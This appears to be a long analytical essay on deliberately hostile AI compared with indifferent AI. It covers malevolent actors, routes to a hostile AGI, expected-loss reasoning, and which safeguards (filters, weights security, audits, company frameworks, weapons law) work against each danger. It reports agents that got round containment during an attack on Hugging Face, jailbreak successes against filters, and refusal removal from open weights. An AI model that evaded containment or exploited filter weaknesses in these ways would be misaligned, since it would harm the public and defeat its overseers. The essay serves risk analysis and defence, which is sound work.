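| Malicious hackers | To steal information or resources, or to destroy infrastructure | The loot, or the destruction itself |
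| Doomsday cults | The end of the world | The end of the world |
| Suicidal people | To die by means of an AI | Relief from despair |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books | Fame |
| Criminals | Machines that take the risk and the blame | Money without arrest |
| People who deny that AI is risky | To prove their point by ignoring precautions | Winning the argument |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | Dangerous AI that justifies their funding | Funding |

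Only the cults and some of the hackers want destruction for its own sake. Any damage the others cause is a means to something else or a result of carelessness. This larger group also includes the operators of GTG-1002, who wanted information.

A general who wants to defeat an army would welcome its immediate surrender, but someone who wanted the worst for its soldiers would be disappointed unless he could still harm them afterwards. The general also has reasons to limit the damage, since he may have to govern the country later and the treatment of his own captured troops depends on how he treats prisoners.

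But an army that wants only victory could still build a hostile machine by mistake. Because progress towards an enemy's surrender is hard to measure, the army might score the machine on enemy deaths, which are easy to count. American commanders in Vietnam used body counts as a measure of progress, which gave officers a reason to inflate them. A machine scored on deaths would gain nothing from a ceasefire and could raise its score by killing soldiers who had surrendered.

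### People who would destroy the world

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagined a future in which every citizen has a button that would destroy the world, and asked who would press it. Someone who pressed it to make humanity extinct would have to want everyone else dead and not care about surviving. This excludes most states and political terrorists (Torres's examples were North Korea and al-Qaeda), because they want to change the world and still live in it. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

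A person could want to wreck civilisation without wanting anyone to die. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a zoning dispute, covered a bulldozer in armour and demolished one building after another in his town before shooting himself. Nobody else died, and residents who sympathised with him said he had made an effort not to injure anyone. Torres wondered what someone like him might do with more powerful tools and a grudge against all of civilisation.

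In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates such people's aims from their motives. Torres lists four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. None of them is to keep people alive and suffering. If an AI built to cause extinction succeeded, the result for people would be much the same as if a paperclip maximiser had killed everyone, even though the AI's builder hated them.

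Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, thought it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. But a lone individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group needs a belief that its members can share. They considered three beliefs the most plausible candidates:

- A corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it.
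- Humanity must disappear so that other species can flourish.
- Ending all human life is the best way to end suffering.

The first two beliefs often leave room for survivors. RISE, a radical environmental group, for example, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed a planet that could still support life. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the third belief. Anyone who sincerely held it would have a particularly strong reason not to build a machine that kept people in misery.

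The best-known group to act on the first belief is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device to cause earthquakes. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the ambitions of such groups have always far exceeded their abilities.

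### Rulers who enjoy cruelty

A ruler commands far more resources than a cult, and some rulers have wanted people to suffer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They were writing about people who score very high on at least some of what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

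- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with no concern for morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration
- psychopathy: boldness and impulsiveness without empathy or guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain

Of the four traits, only sadism involves wanting others to suffer for its own sake. The other three mostly make a person readier to hurt anyone who is in the way, so a ruler with all three could still be closer to an indifferent optimiser than to a hostile one.

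Althaus and Baumann cited evidence of sadism as well as ruthlessness. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over. Watching it repeatedly in private did not deter other plotters, as a public execution might, so the removal test used earlier on AI systems suggests that cruelty was an end in itself.

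They also cited research suggesting that people with these traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population. Such people often crave power, and the traits might help them get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people are malevolent and that each of them is five times as likely as anyone else to become a ruler. About 5% of rulers would then be malevolent, or roughly 10 out of 200 instead of two.

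The historical evidence is weaker than these examples make it seem. Researchers can't give personality tests to dead dictators, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Political instability or extreme ideologies might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann replied that some leaders, such as Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, rose to power in fairly autocratic systems but enacted comparatively beneficial policies, which suggests that the individual matters. They also cited a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Still, they called the evidence linking malevolent rulers to wider dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak".

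A ruler might want people to suffer out of moral conviction rather than sadism. The essay *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes fanatics who believe that inflicting extreme suffering on wrongdoers is morally good, and who may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer. It quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. A fanatical ruler might be gentle at home and still order an AI to punish unbelievers for as long as it could keep them alive. Such a belief can also spread through a movement, which would give him loyal staff that a lone sadist would struggle to find.

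### What holds builders back

The threat of retaliation restrains most governments, because a ruler who set a hostile AI on a neighbouring country would invite an attack on his own. But the threat works only if someone is able to retaliate and the attacker wants to avoid it. It does not deter a suicidal lone attacker, and it would no longer deter a ruler whose AI had already disarmed everyone else.

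Builders would also be in danger from their own machine. It might attack a builder who changed his mind, as in the earlier case of the two business rivals, or wrongly identify him or his family as the enemy. A cautious ruler could get most of what he wanted from soldiers and police, who are easier to recall.

Many of the rest lack the skill to do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman noted that the danger from terrorists depends on what it takes to build a superintelligence. If it takes an enormous data centre, terrorists will probably never have one, although a radicalised employee with access might be able to misuse it. If it takes only a laptop with internet access to rented computers, many more people could try.

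Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million would end humanity if they could, or 800 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill and equipment, and having them is unrelated to the wish, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If better tools raise the share with the means to one in 100, the expected number rises to eight without anyone becoming more malevolent.

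People who lack the skill to build an advanced AI system could copy a finished one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies one avoids that expense and pays only to run it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so nobody has to steal them. Developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring them.

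Cruel rulers have also had to die eventually. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's traditional gods in favour of one, and after his death the old religion returned. An AI that kept enforcing his wishes could have prevented that. Althaus and Baumann imagined Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superintelligence and the technology to live for ever. Such a ruler might gain permanent control of the Earth, with nobody left to restrain his sadism.

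### Routes from a malevolent person to a hostile AI

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) sets out what would have to happen for ill will to produce a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The paper covers an AGI that values punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake, and explicitly excludes one that values paperclips. Every route to a hostile AGI requires somebody to develop AGI first.

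| Route | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Independent development | A malevolent group builds an AGI by itself, and no other AGI immediately overpowers it |
| Stolen work | The group spies on or hacks a leading laboratory, or obtains what somebody else took from one |
| Control from inside or above | An important employee, or a political body with power over the laboratory, gives its AGI harmful values |
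| Outside attack | A hacker corrupts the AGI permanently |
| Milder ill will | Someone whose own values would not lead to catastrophe produces a hostile AGI anyway |

The last route could begin with somebody who only wants to spite a laboratory and reverses the sign of its AGI's goal. This would lead to catastrophe only if the original goal, unlike a paperclip maximiser's, concerned welfare on a large scale. Ill will could also grow worse if an AGI tried to work out what its owner would want after long reflection. It might conclude that an owner with a strong desire for revenge would want something far worse than he had asked for.

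Each route is unlikely because it requires several things to happen, but having several routes raises the total probability. If a route has four steps, and each has a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole route has a one in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least one of five such routes occurs is about one in 2,000. These figures are invented, and Buhler put no numbers on his steps.

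He thought malevolent people deserve special attention partly because they are more likely than others to want to make their values permanent. He argued that someone who carelessly creates a paperclip maximiser probably won't have tried hard to keep its goal from changing. This difference seems smaller than he suggested, because if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, the paperclip maximiser would protect its goal itself.

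He also gave several reasons to doubt that malevolent people should be a separate concern. Ordinary security would stop many of them, since a hacker with no malevolent aims is more likely to break into a laboratory first and sell what he finds to malevolent buyers. Equally bad outcomes could happen without malevolent people, through AI systems that become spiteful in competition or through near misses. Publicity about the danger might give somebody the idea. Malevolent people also seem much more likely to cause extinction than suffering on an astronomical scale, so stopping them matters less to anyone who doubts that humanity's future would be good. He remained quite uncertain and thought these objections might be as strong as his own case.

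### How assessments compare malicious use with loss of control

Bengio and colleagues report much better evidence of malicious use than of loss of control. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and both they and state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks, though data on how often this happens and how much harm it does is limited. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe it as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

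They used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at that time were not capable enough to cause loss of control. In the attack on Hugging Face about seven months later, agents got round some of the measures meant to contain them, but OpenAI was still able to deactivate the model behind most of the agents.

The two categories overlap when somebody tells an AI to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues mention three possible motives: malicious intent, a belief that people should have less control over AI, and an emotional attachment to an AI that makes someone want to free it. They don't know how common such motives are. They say that a "more common concern" is misalignment, in which an AI's behaviour conflicts with what people intend, but this compares how often people worry about the two dangers, not how likely they are.

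Evidence of malicious use is also a poor guide to the danger from hostile machines, because the tools involved rarely have a hostile goal. Thousands of AI-assisted frauds would show that criminals use whatever works, but would be very weak evidence about whether anyone will build a system with the score −*w*.

Writers who have compared the two motives think indifference is the more likely cause of catastrophe. Torres thought a superintelligence was more likely to destroy humanity because people were in its way than out of malevolence. Torres also thought that far more people could cause a global disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman rated the chance that terrorists would destroy humanity or cause comparable harm "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. But they were writing about groups and individuals outside government, so their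 judgment doesn't cover a cruel ruler with a national AI programme.

Researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance of AI catastrophe as a whole. A 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and all of them predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

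None of them separates an AI that aims to make people suffer from one that is indifferent to them. No well-known survey or assessment gives a probability for an AI built to bring about the worst outcome for its target. The reasons above suggest that this is much less likely than an indifferent catastrophe, but they don't show whether it is 10 times or a million times less likely.

AI could also cause a catastrophe without either kind of machine. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumed that nobody builds anything like a paperclip maximiser and that no single power dominates the world. In his scenario, cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons and unemployment make one another worse until civilisation collapses or a permanent dictatorship takes over. Malicious people would cause some of the damage, but none of them would need to want the final result. Bales argued only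 that this is plausible enough to deserve study.

### Weighing probability against severity

A common way to compare risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of each multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that an indifferent AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that deliberate worst-case harm has a 0.1% chance. If we count the loss from the first as 1, its expected loss is 0.1. If deliberate harm would be *M* times as bad, its expected loss is 0.001 × *M*. The two expected losses are equal when *M* is 100.

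The earlier dispute over severity produced three values of *M* for a machine that fills the future with misery.

| How many times worse than extinction, *M* | Expected loss from indifferent AI | Expected loss from deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 12.5 billion | 0.1 | 12.5 million |

In the first row, indifferent AI matters 50 times as much as deliberate harm. In the second, the two matter about equally, and in the third, indifferent AI hardly matters compared with deliberate harm. People who agree about both probabilities can therefore disagree about which danger matters more.

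The break-even value also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Deliberate harm would have to be 10 times as bad as indifferent AI to matter as much if its chance were 1%, and 10,000 times as bad if its chance were 0.001%. These comparisons apply only to a machine that targets everyone, not to one with a narrow target such as the thousand villagers.

Where people should put their effort depends on how much they can reduce each risk, as well as on expected loss. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem below the organisation's top priorities because the organisation knows of fewer high-impact ways to work on it. But a small risk can be the better one to work on if it is easier to reduce. With *M* at 100, cutting the chance of deliberate harm from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce expected loss by 0.05. The same reduction for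 indifferent AI would require cutting its chance from 10% to 5%.

### Objections to reasoning from tiny probabilities

Multiplying probability by loss gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of lives saved is a thousand, so by this calculation you should hand over the wallet. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more lives. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is enough reason to believe in God.

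In the last row of the table, where *M* is 12.5 billion, deliberate harm would also matter more than indifferent AI even if its chance were one in a billion. Some philosophers accept such conclusions because every rule for avoiding them has odd consequences. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a million, for instance, may ignore a million separate dangers that together are likely to be fatal. Others think it reasonable to disregard very small probabilities, or to prefer a good chance of preventing an ordinary disaster to a tiny chance of preventing a huge one.

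The probabilities are also unreliable. Nobody has enough experience of hostile superintelligence to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and that difference changes the expected loss by a factor of a thousand. People who look for the scenario with the highest expected loss will also tend to pick one whose probability they have overestimated. The drug-design program's ranking of molecules had the same problem.

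Efforts to prevent such a rare event could make it more likely. A campaign warning about machines built for torture might inspire someone to try to build one. If the original chance was one in a billion, even a slight increase could outweigh all the good the campaign did.

These objections are much stronger against a chance of one in a billion than against the 0.1% in the illustration. People sensibly wear seat belts on journeys that have far less than a 0.1% chance of killing them. The estimate for hostile AI should also change with events. For example, if a government with a record of torture took control of a leading AI company, 0.1% might look too low.

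## Which safeguards work against one danger and fail against the other?

A safeguard that works well against one kind of dangerous AI may do nothing against another, because most safeguards need somebody's cooperation. A limit on what an AI may do protects people only if the builder installs it, and a filter on customers' requests helps only if the danger comes from a customer.

| Safeguard | Against a wrong goal nobody intended | Against someone who wants to do harm |
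|---|---|---|
| Making the AI do what its operator intends | Addresses the cause | Gives a malicious operator a better tool |
| Limits on side effects; accepting shutdown | Helps if the limits hold | A malicious builder can leave them out |
| Refusals, filters and customer screening | Does little inside the developer's own systems | Helps against outsiders |
| Protecting model weights | Doesn't change the goal, but makes it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere | Helps against thieves |
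| Containment and monitoring | Helps | Helps unless the person in charge is the culprit |
| Outside audits | Helps | Helps if the builder can't refuse them |

### Obedience serves every operator

Indifferent optimisers do damage because their scores leave out things people care about. The copper machine in the earlier example would spare the villagers' wells if it did what well-meaning owners intended. But following its owner's intentions more faithfully would also make the machine more useful to someone who wanted to ruin the villagers. ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity, failed partly because it was bad at turning an instruction into results.

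Imagine that 1,000 people each run a powerful AI, and that two of those people want to do harm. Each AI either does what its operator intends or causes an accident.

| | AI does what its operator intends 50% of the time | AI does so 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents among the 998 well-meaning operators | 499 | about 10 |
| Successful attacks by the two malicious operators | 1 | about 2 |

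Making the AI more obedient prevents about 489 accidents and adds slightly less than one attack. Ignoring any accidents the malicious operators have, the change is worth making unless an attack is more than 499 times as bad as an accident. If an accident means extinction and an attack means a future of misery, people who think misery is 101 times as bad as extinction should welcome the change. People who think it is 12.5 billion times as bad should not, unless something else stops the two malicious operators.

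Developers can try to avoid this trade-off by training an AI to refuse harmful orders, even from its operator. But the AI then has to judge for itself what counts as harmful, and it could also overrule its operator for bad reasons.

### Limits that a malicious builder can leave out

Engineers could subtract points from an AI's score for every change it makes beyond its task. The copper machine would lose points for each well it spoiled. The same penalty would do little to protect the target of a hostile machine, because the machine's task is to hurt that target.

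A malicious builder can also omit the penalty. Pistono and Yampolskiy observed that inverting the usual safety advice would often produce a dangerous system. Surrogate goals and Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from any that could cause fates worse than death have the same weakness, since both require a builder who wants them.

The malicious builder would probably keep some safeguards for his own benefit. He has a reason to install an off switch, because a hostile machine might turn on him. He may also want to spare his own side, much as Stuxnet left most of the computers it reached undamaged. An off switch protects the target only if someone other than the builder can use it. For example, Anthropic could stop the GTG-1002 spies from using Claude because they needed accounts with the company.

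### Controls on customers

Developers can refuse dangerous requests, filter what a model reads and writes, and check who their customers are. Anthropic does all three. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is less restricted and is for approved users.

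Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a later model. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older, weaker model, but plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Organisations can apply to a separate verification programme if the safeguards interfere with their biological research.

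These controls also block legitimate requests. If one biology request in 100,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one it could catch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

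Customer controls don't protect against an AI with a wrong goal inside the company that made it. OpenAI was testing the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, so there was no customer to screen. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed, while employees were trying it out, in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

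### Why a filter's failure rate can mislead

Suppose a filter fails on one input in 10,000. If ordinary customers send 1,000 requests that resemble a random sample of inputs, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

The figure of one in 10,000 is correct for ordinary users, who, like Wiener's Augustinian devil, aren't looking for the filter's weakest point. But if a malicious customer finds an input that gets through and sends it 1,000 times, the filter will fail all 1,000 times unless someone fixes the flaw.

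The developer can make the input harder to find. If the customer tries inputs at random, he will need 10,000 attempts on average. If the developer closes the customer's account after 50 attempts, his chance of success is about 0.5%, but if he can open 200 accounts, it rises to about 63%. Customer screening, record-keeping and the speed with which the developer repairs flaws therefore matter as much as the filter's accuracy.

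In early 2025 Anthropic tested a filter on 10,000 computer-written attempts to get forbidden information about weapons. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within about a week four determined people had passed all eight of its levels.

More recent results are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind of method for getting past a model's safeguards. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in practice, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its safety against misuse therefore depends heavily on those extra safeguards.

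Those filters work only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people working through outside vendors, who held some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in that time. A software setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

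Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tested the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is some evidence that little harm resulted, but it is almost no evidence of how well the filters work. Few people may have known about the gap, and a malicious person who did could have used the access as much as he wanted without finding a flaw in any filter.

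A capable AI can also search for weaknesses, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If an indifferent AI looks for the rare cases where a safeguard fails, the average failure rate is no more reassuring than it would be against a malicious customer doing the same.

### Security and outside audits

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that a safety mechanism that can't resist malicious people doesn't work. They also proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security": every security system eventually fails. Ordinary cybersecurity can tolerate a few successful attacks, but they thought a single failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery.

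Their theorem rests on a long list of examples, such as picked locks and forged signatures, rather than a proof. A lock can still work if it delays a burglar until the police arrive. AI security can work the same way if someone is watching and can intervene in time.

Some security measures work whatever the source of the danger. Keeping a model on a computer cut off from the internet makes it harder for a thief to copy the model and for the model to send itself elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has added a program that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. This check could stop the agent from deleting a company's files, whether a malicious user ordered the deletion or the agent attempted it without being told to.

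After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving its Astra models or cybersecurity, and kept many of those jobs paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring Astra's full work records, including its written reasoning, and required a test of whether the model behaves as intended (an alignment test) before wider internal use.

Outside audits can find problems that a company has missed or does not want to disclose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. An auditor with enough access might discover an accidental flaw or an employee's sabotage.

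A group building a hostile AI in secret would not invite auditors. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected such a group to oppose any worldwide oversight board, perhaps by spreading doubt about whether AI is dangerous or by persuading one small country to stay out of a treaty. Voluntary audits are therefore most useful with developers who are already fairly careful. To restrain the others, governments would need to require audits and have a way to find undeclared projects.

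### The dispute over open weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer close a user's account, count failed attempts or switch off a faulty copy. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove nearly all the refusals from a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

Those who favour open weights argue that secrecy is dangerous too. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought secret software would give a malevolent group ideal cover. They also cited Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They noted that more people have tried to fix software than to do damage with it.

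Their argument was about source code, which a programmer can read. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, so publishing them reveals much less. Kerckhoffs's principle also requires the key to stay secret, but publishing the weights leaves nothing secret to protect the model's safeguards.

But open weights let researchers experiment on a model, which can help them find an accidental wrong goal before it does serious harm. Domingues and colleagues could compare emergent misalignment in eight models because those models were freely available. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such access to the model behind most of the agents.

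A second argument for wide access is that it gives a cruel ruler's opponents tools similar to his. If only a few companies or governments have advanced AI, fewer people can resist a ruler who takes control of one of them. But wide access may also give him a model he would otherwise have to build or steal.

Pistono and Yampolskiy recognised the opposite danger, that open release would let people without much technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, but they did not know how to prevent it. Having more defenders than attackers helps most when defenders can undo the damage. Thousands of programmers can repair a flaw in a web browser within days, but protecting everyone from a new disease takes much longer.

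The case for openness is therefore stronger for models whose worst uses would cause harm that people could detect and repair. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause mass death, since one bad user may do more harm than thousands of others do good, and the developer can't recall the model after release. Developers could give outside researchers supervised access to such a model. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but it would not address the worry about concentrated power, because the developer would remain in control.

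### Two sets of company rules

Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they do about them. For a long time, the parts in force were mainly about misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a report on the risk from Anthropic's own models, wrote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far applied primarily to serious human misuse. Its commitments on misalignment were for more capable future models.

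By September 2026 Anthropic was judging both dangers, but by different standards. The Anthropic system card for Opus 5.5 uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment separately, as "low".

The weapons thresholds are based on what a malicious person could do with the model's help, whether or not the model has goals of its own. The misalignment rating depends on what the model might do on its own and whether the company would catch it. A model could therefore pass either assessment and fail the other.

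Both verdicts depend on judgment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold in 2026 from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking new weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company said its models might give significant help but did not meet the revised threshold. A "not CB-2" verdict is therefore less reassuring than it was under the old wording. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

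A deliberately hostile AI does not fit neatly into either assessment. If an employee secretly trained a model to harm people, the danger would come from a malicious person but would appear in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers this case in its chapter on misalignment and separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That claim applies to Anthropic's own models, and a company's framework does not restrain a government that builds its own.

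OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes a similar distinction. It covers released models and, in some cases, also covers internal models for risks that arise when an AI gets round human oversight. The distinction makes sense because a misaligned model may do damage before its release, whereas customers can't misuse a model until they have access to it. A summary by AESOP Academy (2026) lists loss of control separately from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) wrote the document partly to explain how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union.

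In September 2026 OpenAI also called for safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

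A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is useful against both dangers, but each danger needs a different argument. For misuse, the developer must show that its safeguards withstand people who keep changing their methods. If the danger is the model's own bad goals, the developer must show either that the model has none or that it couldn't act on them, which is difficult when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

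Developers also have to act when they can't make the case that a system is safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of one kind while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. The company made both decisions itself, and a developer that cared less about the risk could have decided differently.

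### Law on autonomous weapons

Company rules do not cover armed forces that build autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Anyone using them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Countries have not agreed on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons.

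The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

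On 21 November 2026 the members reached a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and recommending whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

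The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings earlier that week. The final text does not settle whether any rules that emerge by 2028 will be legally binding.

The Red Cross wants governments to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The first ban would mostly address accidents, including harm by machines with no hostile goal, while the second would address deliberate harm to people, even by a weapon that works perfectly. The second ban would probably not cover the Harpy drone, which searches for radar signals, although its attacks can kill the radar's crew.

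A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminal organisations could more easily get hold of weapons that target people unless governments prohibited them. Such groups would probably not obey a ban, but one that stopped governments from producing the weapons in large numbers could still make them harder to buy or steal.
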